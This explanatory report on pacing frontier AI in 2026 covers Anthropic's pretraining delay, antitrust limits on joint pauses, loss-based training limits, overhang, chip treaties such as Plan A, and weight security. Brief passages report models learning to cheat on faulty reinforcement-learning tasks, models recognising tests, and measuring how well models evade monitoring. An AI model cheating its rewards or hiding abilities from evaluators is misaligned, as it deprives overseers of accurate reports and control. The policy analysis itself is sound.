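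On 30 November, Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI could take over its own improvement, and pace frontier development. He also described what Anthropic was already doing. The company will experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

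Anthropic's biggest sacrifice was a delay to pretraining. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), it put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called this "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By his figures, the delay could use up much of a lead over an American rival but only a small part of the lead over China.

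Amodei still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### The antitrust obstacle

AI companies that agree to slow down together may break American competition law. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But they treat some agreements as illegal regardless of the reasons for them, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause looks much like one of these, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

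Even if a court did weigh both sides, it might not accept safety as an excuse. Engineers once defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product.

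The legal risk depends on the design of the pause. Felstead compares several versions of a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it, and other developers then stop work on similar models.

| Form of the pause | Antitrust risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | low | there is no agreement |
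| Each company signs a contract with a shared auditor | intermediate | one company's failed test still limits what the others can sell |
| The companies sign a formal agreement | high | competitors promise each other to limit output |

Commitments, verification and penalties would make a pause more reliable, but they would also help prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement under antitrust law. The pause with the least legal risk is therefore the one that binds rivals least. Regulators could reduce this problem by publishing guidance, and Congress could remove most of it by requiring developers to stop at certain capability thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead also mentions a 2023 open letter that asked all developers to pause training for six months. None did, and he thinks this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

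### Is it worth going first?

Anthropic claims that if one developer pauses alone, the main effect is to change who leads. Anthropic has a financial interest in this claim because it earns money by continuing. The claim is also plausible when rivals are only months behind, if they don't pause too. Much of the argument since September has been about whether rivals would follow the example.

Some safety campaigners want each company to stop on its own and raise the alarm. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but criticised this strategy in the autumn, and Mowshowitz (2026) defended it in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of it. In Irving's version, a leading company stops its capability research, moves those researchers to alignment and products, and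 resumes if nobody follows. This limits the company's losses if its rivals take advantage. Irving admits that a conditional pause is difficult because the company has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others are responding.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further and wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. Negotiations for an international slowdown would follow. Development would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead.

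Some evidence suggests that other developers copy restraint. After OpenAI withheld GPT-2, the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington also released their text generator, GROVER, in stages, and Hugging Face kept some of its models private. In 2026 Z.ai first offered GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview, and Moonshot left hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's later training. Neither Chinese company has said it was copying Anthropic, and each still published its model's weights.

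When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He is praising his own strategy, but CA23 (2026), a critic of that strategy, accepts in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company that races in order to set an example also makes its rivals race harder. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field.

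One developer's restraint may bring a worthwhile delay even if no others follow. In the example with ten developers, suppose the yearly chance of release stays at 10% each. The average wait for the first release is then about 11.4 months. If one developer drops out, it rises to about 12.7 months, a delay of between five and six weeks. With only two developers, one dropping out would double the average wait, from 4.7 years to 9.5.

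A leader can gain more time than an average developer, up to the length of its lead, but that lead may be short when it matters most. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead when it reaches the most capable AI it thinks it can control.

Carlsmith estimates how much a delay must reduce the risk from AI to be worthwhile. He supposes that safe superintelligence could end ordinary death and remove other threats to humanity, so waiting for it leaves people exposed to both for longer. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of a non-AI catastrophe that ends humanity's future at about 0.1%. A year's delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives future generations. He thinks that is easy to achieve for at least the first few years.

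The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only people alive today and reaches a more cautious answer: a delay of a few years at most. Both calculations assume an effective worldwide slowdown, which no company can bring about alone.

### Which restraints survive

One developer can't keep a capability out of the world for good by refusing to build or release it if others can and want to. Restraint failed in this way with GPT-2, when a copy cost about $50,000, and the case of GLM-5.3 shows that it can also fail for a frontier ability that few developers could match.

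Holding back a faulty model works much better, as with GPT-6.1 Astra. So do stronger security and more careful alignment work, which make a developer's own models less dangerous whatever its rivals do. Carlsmith notes that a company that joins a race can add its own chance of disaster to everyone else's. If so, staying out lowers the total risk even though the race goes on.

A short restriction is also useful if defenders use the time well, as they did with Mythos Preview, but it would help much less against biological weapons.

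Keeping weights private is still valuable because publishing the weights of a dangerous model would let thousands more people misuse it or train it further, most of whom could never have built one. The simple ten-developer example leaves this out. A developer that keeps its weights private removes itself from the list of ten and also keeps the list from growing, at least until somebody else publishes a similar model.

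Governments can make companies hold back when they would not choose to. In summer 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks. Nolan reports that OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials judged its capabilities to be similar. Anthropic's own caution could not have made OpenAI wait, but the government had power over both companies. It had no comparable power over Z.ai, which published GLM-5.3 later that summer.

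## Does a pause in training stop AI systems from getting stronger?

A pause in large training runs would slow AI progress but not stop it, because developers could keep improving the models they already have. One estimate, based on open-weight models, is that holding pretraining at a fixed level would at most halve the rate of improvement. How much time a pause gains overall depends on how far research advances during it, because developers could use all the better methods they had found when large training runs resumed.

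### What a training pause leaves running

If the leading developers agreed to stop all very large training runs, they could still build better scaffolds, although these add less to new models than they did to old ones. They could also give models more compute for each task and continue reinforcement learning on finished models, which is how Moonshot made Kimi K3 much better at hacking within a few months. Chip makers would keep selling faster chips.

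Researchers could also use small experiments to look for better training methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. In runs of 10^19 FLOP, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Each run used a ten-millionth of the compute of a 10^26-FLOP run. The tests were fairly easy and the gains may differ at larger scales, but a lot of useful research would fit under any likely ceiling on training compute.

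How much of this work a pause would affect depends on what it restricts. A compute ceiling forbids training runs above a set number of operations. A loss limit forbids models that predict text better than an agreed level. A cap on research compute limits the chips a company may use to develop better models, whatever the size of each run. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a pause that begins when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

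| What could still improve | Does a compute ceiling affect it? | Does a loss limit? | Does a pause after a failed test? | Does a cap on research compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolds | no | no | if developers retest the model with them | slightly |
| Run-time compute | no | no | if the tests use as much of it | only in research |
| Reinforcement learning on old models | only if the ceiling counts it | no | if developers retest the model afterwards | yes |
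| Training methods | no | no | only in the areas where work stops | yes, it slows the search |
| Chips | no | no | no | no |

Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, developers who stop work study the capability and resume only after meeting agreed safety conditions. The pause applies however the model gained the capability, including through a new scaffold or further training, as long as somebody runs the tests again.

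A failed test comes late, because the model's weights already exist and somebody could steal them. The tests also have to reveal the ability, which gets harder as models become better at recognising tests. A developer can measure pretraining loss before it starts post-training, so a loss limit could stop development earlier. This is partly why OpenAI and Anthropic discussed such a limit publicly, and in unusual detail, in late 2026.

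### What loss measures

During pretraining, a model reads a text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is low if it gave high probabilities to the tokens that did come next:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens, and p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gave to the correct token at each position. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. Researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity", because perplexity is e^L.

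On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that post-training methods mainly put it to use. He published the company's loss figures even though competitors would learn where OpenAI stood. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

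OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These differences are larger than they look because they add up over every token. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averages over tokens, the model at 0.76 assigns a typical 100-token passage of this code about 10 billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 does.

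Pachocki expected further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he did not know which ones. He also expected the main ways of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable. So he proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone was a successor to current monitoring of a model's written reasoning. Davidmanheim (2026) reprints the passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* and notes that OpenAI staff quickly said this was not a specific proposal.

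### Why did loss start falling faster?

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis of OpenAI's data for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the method, and METR's range is four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

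At the faster rate, a developer could get from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months, compared with nearly three years at the old rate. If the trend continues, a limit near 0.70 could therefore start to bind in 2027.

The worrying explanation is that AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027. A forum user, gw (2026), offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research and a lot of unused compute within a few months. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw does not claim to have proved this explanation, but thinks it should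 be the default until someone offers a better one.

The way OpenAI measured loss could also explain part of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact. Newer models train more heavily on code, and OpenAI measured loss on code. OpenAI also admits that its sample is small. But Anthropic's loss on different data seems to have fallen faster in 2026 too, though less clearly, so the measurement probably doesn't explain all of the acceleration.

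A bigger puzzle is that broad indexes of ability show no matching change in 2026, though they had accelerated earlier. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew nearly twice as fast from April 2024 as before, as developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss hardly moved in that period. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2's loss was only slightly better than GPT-4's, almost three years later.

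METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, so a model can improve by thinking longer even if it gets no better at predicting text. They call this only a possible explanation, but one result from Epoch AI fits it. Progress accelerated in the reasoning era on three measures, but not on a machine-learning test that allowed five attempts and no outside tools.

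### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December. He welcomed Pachocki's data, published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. His most important evidence was a set of models with similar loss but very different ability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives the figures, using Anthropic's internal index of ability.

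| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about the same as the two below | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | about the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about the same | 140 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5. Anthropic and OpenAI use different code to measure loss, so the Claude figures are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

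Kaplan also thinks a loss limit would be easy to evade. A developer could change its training or the format of the evaluation so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be highly capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but a subtler one might look like a normal research decision.

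Kaplan's remaining objection is that if a limit covers only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Reinforcement learning rewards any behavior that scores well, so a badly designed task can teach a model to cheat. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement learning tasks and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

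Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against limiting loss alone, but Pachocki did not propose that. He wrote of "other measurements", and Larsen and colleagues note that he himself listed advances outside pretraining among the problems. Kaplan wants developers to track three more things: a model's overall ability after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. All three would be hard to turn into limits. For example, a developer can lower its model's ability score by testing it with a poor scaffold.

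Differences between companies are easier to correct for. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, and each token is easier to predict, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit than they are. Measuring loss per character would remove most of this distortion. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset for all the companies.

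### How much would a loss limit slow progress?

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much models improve without better pretraining. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured the loss of the base model behind each one, adjusting for differences in how they split text. He then fitted an equation of this form:

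ability = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date)

The last term measures the improvement over time among models with equally good pretraining. It was 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's index, with a 95% range of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the progress would have continued at a fixed pretraining loss. The result changed little whether loss was measured on code, web pages or other text.

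Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading closed models. If it does, a loss limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Progress could slow by less than that, because companies facing a limit would move people and chips from pretraining to post-training. But developers of open-weight models often train on the outputs of stronger closed models, many of which had better pretraining. A limit that applied to everyone would hold back those closed models too, so 52% may overstate how much progress could continue. Post-training might also reach its own limits after a few years on the same base models, and 18 months of data is too short a record to test this.

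The average also obscures the most important case, in which post-training alone produces a superhuman AI researcher. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that current base models are already good enough for this. Such a system could probably help its owner build something smarter despite the limit.

They favour the proposal anyway, because it would slow at least part of the work and companies could extend and correct a first shared standard later. But they think it would do less good than other ways of pacing development, and they would like it much more if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, prefers a cap on compute, followed by mandatory delays before companies use their new models.

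### The overhang objection

A pause may only postpone progress. While large training runs stop, researchers keep finding better methods and companies keep buying chips. People in AI safety call this build-up of unused progress an overhang. When the pause ends, developers apply it all in their next models, so capabilities rise suddenly and everyone has less time to adapt than if progress had been steady.

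A simple calculation shows when this objection works. Suppose that during a pause of D years, research continues at a fraction r of its normal speed. If g is again the yearly factor by which better methods cut the compute needed, developers end the pause with a stored gain of

g^(r × D)

and if they apply it immediately, they end up D × (1 − r) years behind where they would otherwise have been. With g = 6, the central estimate by Ho and colleagues, a one-year pause gives these results:

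| Research speed during the pause | Stored gain in efficiency | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| normal | 6-fold | none |
| half | 2.4-fold | 6 months |
| one tenth | 1.2-fold | about 11 months |

Even in the first row, nobody trains a stronger base model for a year. The world gets a year to prepare but then faces the whole jump in capability when training resumes. Chips would make the jump larger, because companies could start with a bigger training run than they could have afforded a year earlier.

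OpenAI's recent history may be an accidental example. If gw is right, the company's loss stayed almost flat for two years while it accumulated research and chips, then fell sharply. The drop was fast but not immediate. gw puts five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and notes that outsiders usually estimate three to four months for a company's largest runs. The case only partly resembles a pause, because OpenAI was also trying to scale up during those two years and its models kept improving through reinforcement learning.

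Stored progress is also a risk during the pause. Larsen and colleagues warn that somebody could leak or steal the unused methods, which would speed up developers outside the agreement. Stein-Perlman thinks that if China stole them, the pause would probably end suddenly.

Supporters of a pause such as Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. For example, a company that moves chips away from research can move them back, and one that delays using a finished model still has it. In their view, an overhang makes a pause harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. The extra time is especially useful for work that hiring more staff can't speed up, such as learning from one generation of models before building the next.

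The size of the jump also depends on how the pause ends. Pachocki has a series of limits in mind, and a small step from one to the next would release only part of the stored progress. Some limits might be permanent. But lifting a limit safely requires evidence that the next models will be safe, and Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find a way to get strong evidence.

Much of this dispute comes from different assumptions about chips and research. The objection assumes that chip supplies keep growing and that research continues at nearly its normal speed without large training runs. Patel and Han's results give it some support, since most of the gain they measured came from better data, which researchers can collect and test cheaply. Supporters of a pause either expect research to slow down, because researchers can confirm many methods only at large scale, or want the pause to restrict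 research directly. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important improvements save far more compute in large runs than in small ones, which supports the expectation of a slowdown. If a pause stops only large runs, the result probably falls between the first two rows of the table, since researchers could do much of their work but not all of it.

### Which pauses would delay a stronger system?

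A compute ceiling delays stronger base models because developers can't build them simply by training on more chips. But the ceiling becomes less effective as methods improve, and a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would already have allowed most of the Claude models released in 2026.

A loss limit doesn't have this problem, because it restricts how well the model predicts text, however little compute the developer used. It is a better way to hold back pretraining than a compute limit, provided that auditors can inspect the training data and methods for tricks. Neither limit covers the reinforcement learning that separated o3 from GPT-4o.

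Slowing that requires limiting the compute that companies use for research and development, which covers pretraining, reinforcement learning and the experiments behind both. In the model by Ryan Greenblatt that Tadepalli uses, halving a company's research compute would slow its software progress by about 27% if its staff stayed the same. The effect on the lasting delay is better than one would expect from that number, because a company that finds fewer methods also has fewer to release later. However, a company could use its chips to serve customers during the pause and return them to research afterwards.

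A waiting period slows the feedback loop in which each model helps to build the next. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, but Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. If a company needed three months to develop each new model and could make progress only with the help of the previous one, a 14-day wait would slow it by about 13%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would slow it by 40% to 50%. In practice, people and older models would keep working during the wait, so the effect would be smaller. A waiting period would slow development most if AI were doing nearly all the research, which is also when a runaway loop would be most likely.

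A pause after a failed test slows overall progress the least, since it begins only when a model has a dangerous ability. It is useful because it stops several companies from developing the same ability before anyone has safeguards for it. For example, when the first model with strong hacking skills appeared, developers could have stopped work on such models while defenders used that model to repair widely used software.

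None of these measures would stop people outside the agreement from improving an open-weight model, though those people would progress more slowly without new models from the leading developers to copy. If their model is already close to a dangerous ability, a pause by the leading developers may not delay them enough to matter.

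## Could compute controls and treaties contain dangerous models?

Governments could force a pause on developers who would never pause voluntarily, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. A treaty between the United States and China could probably prevent most dangerous training for several years, and perhaps for a decade if it also slowed research. It could do much less to contain a model whose weights are already public.

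### What "containment" can mean

People who want to contain dangerous AI may have any of three aims in mind, and each needs different controls.

| Aim | What it needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent anyone from building a dangerous model | inspectors who can find nearly all large groups of AI chips and check their use | a hidden data centre, or methods so efficient that a small one is enough |
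| Keep a dangerous model's weights from spreading | strong security at every developer that has such a model, and no decision to publish | one theft, leak or release |
| Limit how widely people can run public weights | rules for hosting companies and control over hardware | private machines, hosts abroad, or smaller models with the same ability |

How much limiting access to hardware achieves depends on the type of catastrophe. Running hundreds of hacking agents takes a lot of computing power, so a hardware shortage would make an attack smaller or slower. But someone who wants advice on a pathogen may need only a few hundred answers, which a single machine can produce.

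### A ban on large training runs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think the halt might have to last decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition, which would sort training runs by size:

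- above 10^24 FLOP, the treaty bans them
- between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need approval, and inspectors check that they use only approved methods
- below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may go ahead

The ban's compute limit is low enough that nobody could train DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) or OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP) again, although people could keep using existing copies. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous.

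To enforce the treaty, intelligence agencies and police would look for chips through sales records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside monitored sites. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would perform 10^22 operations in about 18 days but need about five years to reach 10^24. A small group could therefore secretly pass 10^22 operations without the required approval, but it would struggle to reach the banned level of 10^24.

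Better methods would gradually undo a limit on chips, so the treaty also restricts research. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think inspectors could enforce the restriction through interviews and whistleblowers because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. This is the hardest part of the treaty to verify, since a researcher can have an idea without using a data centre. But it also protects against sudden jumps in efficiency, such as the transformer, which alone cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

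The treaty has to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years. Members could therefore impose sanctions on a country that did not pause and, if those failed, disrupt its project by other means.

If a model that could cause a catastrophe already exists, governments have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, and Scher and colleagues say this requires more invasive measures. Their treaty would not take GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 away from anyone who has the weights. Small-scale further training would also escape notice. *Deep Ignorance* used two chips for 17 hours to teach its models new biology, whereas two H100s would need nearly five months to reach 10^22 FLOP.

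### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published a different proposal, Plan A, in July 2026. Computing power would keep growing under this plan, but only where rivals could inspect it. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, describes it in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips. They would also find existing chips and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could enter. The monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare.

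Both countries would then raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI that matches the best human experts and spend about a decade using it to work on alignment and other problems. Companies would have to publish their training methods so that outsiders could check them and nobody could build up a secret lead.

The plan estimates that 98.5% of existing chips would be located. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, similarly says in an interview that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that owners could declare (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion.

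According to Astral Codex Ten, a secret project using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach runaway self-improvement. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* includes a comment by one of the plan's authors, who estimates that a hidden project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal, and about a 10% chance of secretly building AI at the level of top experts before 2040. The same author sees a 50% chance that the deal itself collapses or seriously weakens by 2040.

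Ryan Greenblatt's formula for research speed makes the decade look plausible if a hidden project has to discover its own methods. With equally good staff and a thirtieth of the research compute, the project would progress about 22% as fast as the leaders had. In ten years it would make a little over two years' worth of their progress. But Plan A would publish everyone else's methods. If those methods became six times as efficient every year, a project with a thirtieth of the compute could match the leaders' old training runs after about two years.

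Plan A therefore depends on regulators slowing research down. Publication was meant to help, because a company gains less from a discovery that its rivals can copy. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's launch post, a podcast host reports that Romeo Dean, who worked on the plan, accepts that regulation must account for most of the slowdown. Hidden projects would also gain less from methods whose compute savings are greatest in large training runs.

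### Can inspectors find the chips?

Export controls provide some discouraging evidence. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of the country's AI computing power. In September 2026, the research group C4ADS (2026) found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia.

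The 98.5% estimate could still be right despite these figures. American officials have been searching for chips in a country whose government doesn't want to help them, while under Plan A both governments would search their own territory. Many smuggled chips may also be in commercial data centres that an inspector could find. But sales records would be a poor starting point for locating chips in China under a treaty, and a government that planned to cheat could direct inspectors away from its own hidden stock.

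Inspectors would also have to look well beyond the famous AI companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the best-resourced developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

Letting computing power grow during a deal would also make the deal's collapse more dangerous. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from the research group Forethought, calculates that the world's AI computing power would increase about 100-fold by 2033 under the plan, and another 100-fold by 2040. By the plan's own estimate, each tenfold increase would make runaway self-improvement about five times faster, so if the deal collapsed in 2033, the resulting race could be 25 times faster than one without the deal.

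To deter cheating, Plan A would put American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could quickly destroy them. Forethought doubts that either government would follow through. The rival would also have to destroy factories and robots, and so most of the physical economy, and the cheating side might already have copied its model weights elsewhere. Forethought leans towards freezing the supply of chips and letting methods improve slowly. This would make a collapse of the agreement less dangerous, but hidden projects can copy methods much more easily than they can obtain chips.

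### How quickly a threshold loses its meaning

If a capability takes C operations to train now, and better methods cut that by a factor g each year, it falls below a threshold T after

t = ln(C / T) / ln(g)

years. The table applies this to a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of g is 6, while Scher and colleagues use 3. The last row supposes that restrictions on research bring it down to 2.

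| Yearly factor g | Years until it falls below 10^24 FLOP | Years until 16 H100s could train it in a year | Years until it falls below 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 9.0 | 13.3 |

A treaty can lower its limits as methods improve, but inspectors then have to look for ever smaller groups of chips. At g = 3, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and about two after two years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous if methods kept improving, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

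That point is still some way off. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. The largest successful training run spread over many locations has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. At g = 3, the share of devices needed would fall to between 0.2 and 0.4% after three years, but this assumes that new methods would work equally well on scattered hardware, which is doubtful.

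A compute threshold can also leave out some of the compute that makes a model capable. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommended using training compute to identify models that deserve further scrutiny, because regulators can measure it and it correlates with ability. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now rely much more on distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training, which the rules often leave out. These omissions matter more when a threshold triggers a ban, with no second check, than when it only triggers testing, because a regulator can set a testing threshold low and let harmless models through afterwards.

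### Does Anthropic's disclosure undermine these plans?

The day after Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, the user backslashN called this "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. Plan A treats published methods as safe because only monitored data centres have enough chips to use them. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, an unmonitored group could use those methods sooner. Another user, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, and that a pause could not last as long.

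Vladimir Nesov replied that the answer depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, since he thinks Anthropic's largest models probably used more than 10^26 FLOP. He guesses that matching Fable 5.2 would take more than 10^26 FLOP even with Anthropic's newest methods. He also guesses that the model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed until January will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

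Nesov's earlier estimate for the Opus 4 models was about four times too high by his own revised figures. If a treaty's designers made the same mistake, then by the formula above, its threshold would stop working about 9 months earlier than they expected at g = 6, or 15 months earlier at g = 3. But if the dangerous capability needs 3 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^26, the threshold would last 7 to 12 months longer. Either change would matter a lot to a treaty designed to last three years, but much less to one that keeps lowering its limits.

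More worryingly, 2001zhaozhao also argues that better methods may be easier to find than people thought. A higher g would shorten every period in the table. According to IT之家, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better methods, but he gave no yearly rate that would replace the existing estimates.

The disclosure most weakens the case for rules that begin at 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 instead, even though it expects the lower threshold to affect its own models more than most competitors'. Its policy framework from that month (Anthropic, 2026) would cover models based on their capabilities, and very large developers based on their revenue and spending.

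In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting the share of compute that companies use to make models more capable, rather than setting a threshold for single runs. Companies would log everything their chips do. Dean and Larsen think thorough audits could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. This is promising for known companies, but a hidden data centre would not keep such a log.

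### Keeping the weights private

The reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below security level 3, which suggests that a determined government could probably steal a dangerous model today. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an earlier study, circulated inside the White House, that reached a similar conclusion about American data centres.

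Plan A would limit the connections to its data centres so severely that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades. Visitors would also be searched for storage devices. For Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights to take 20 years to copy, the connection could carry only about 2 kilobytes a second, or roughly 550 tokens of text. An isolated research site could work within that limit, but a service with millions of users sends out far more, so its operators would need a way to check that the outgoing traffic was text.

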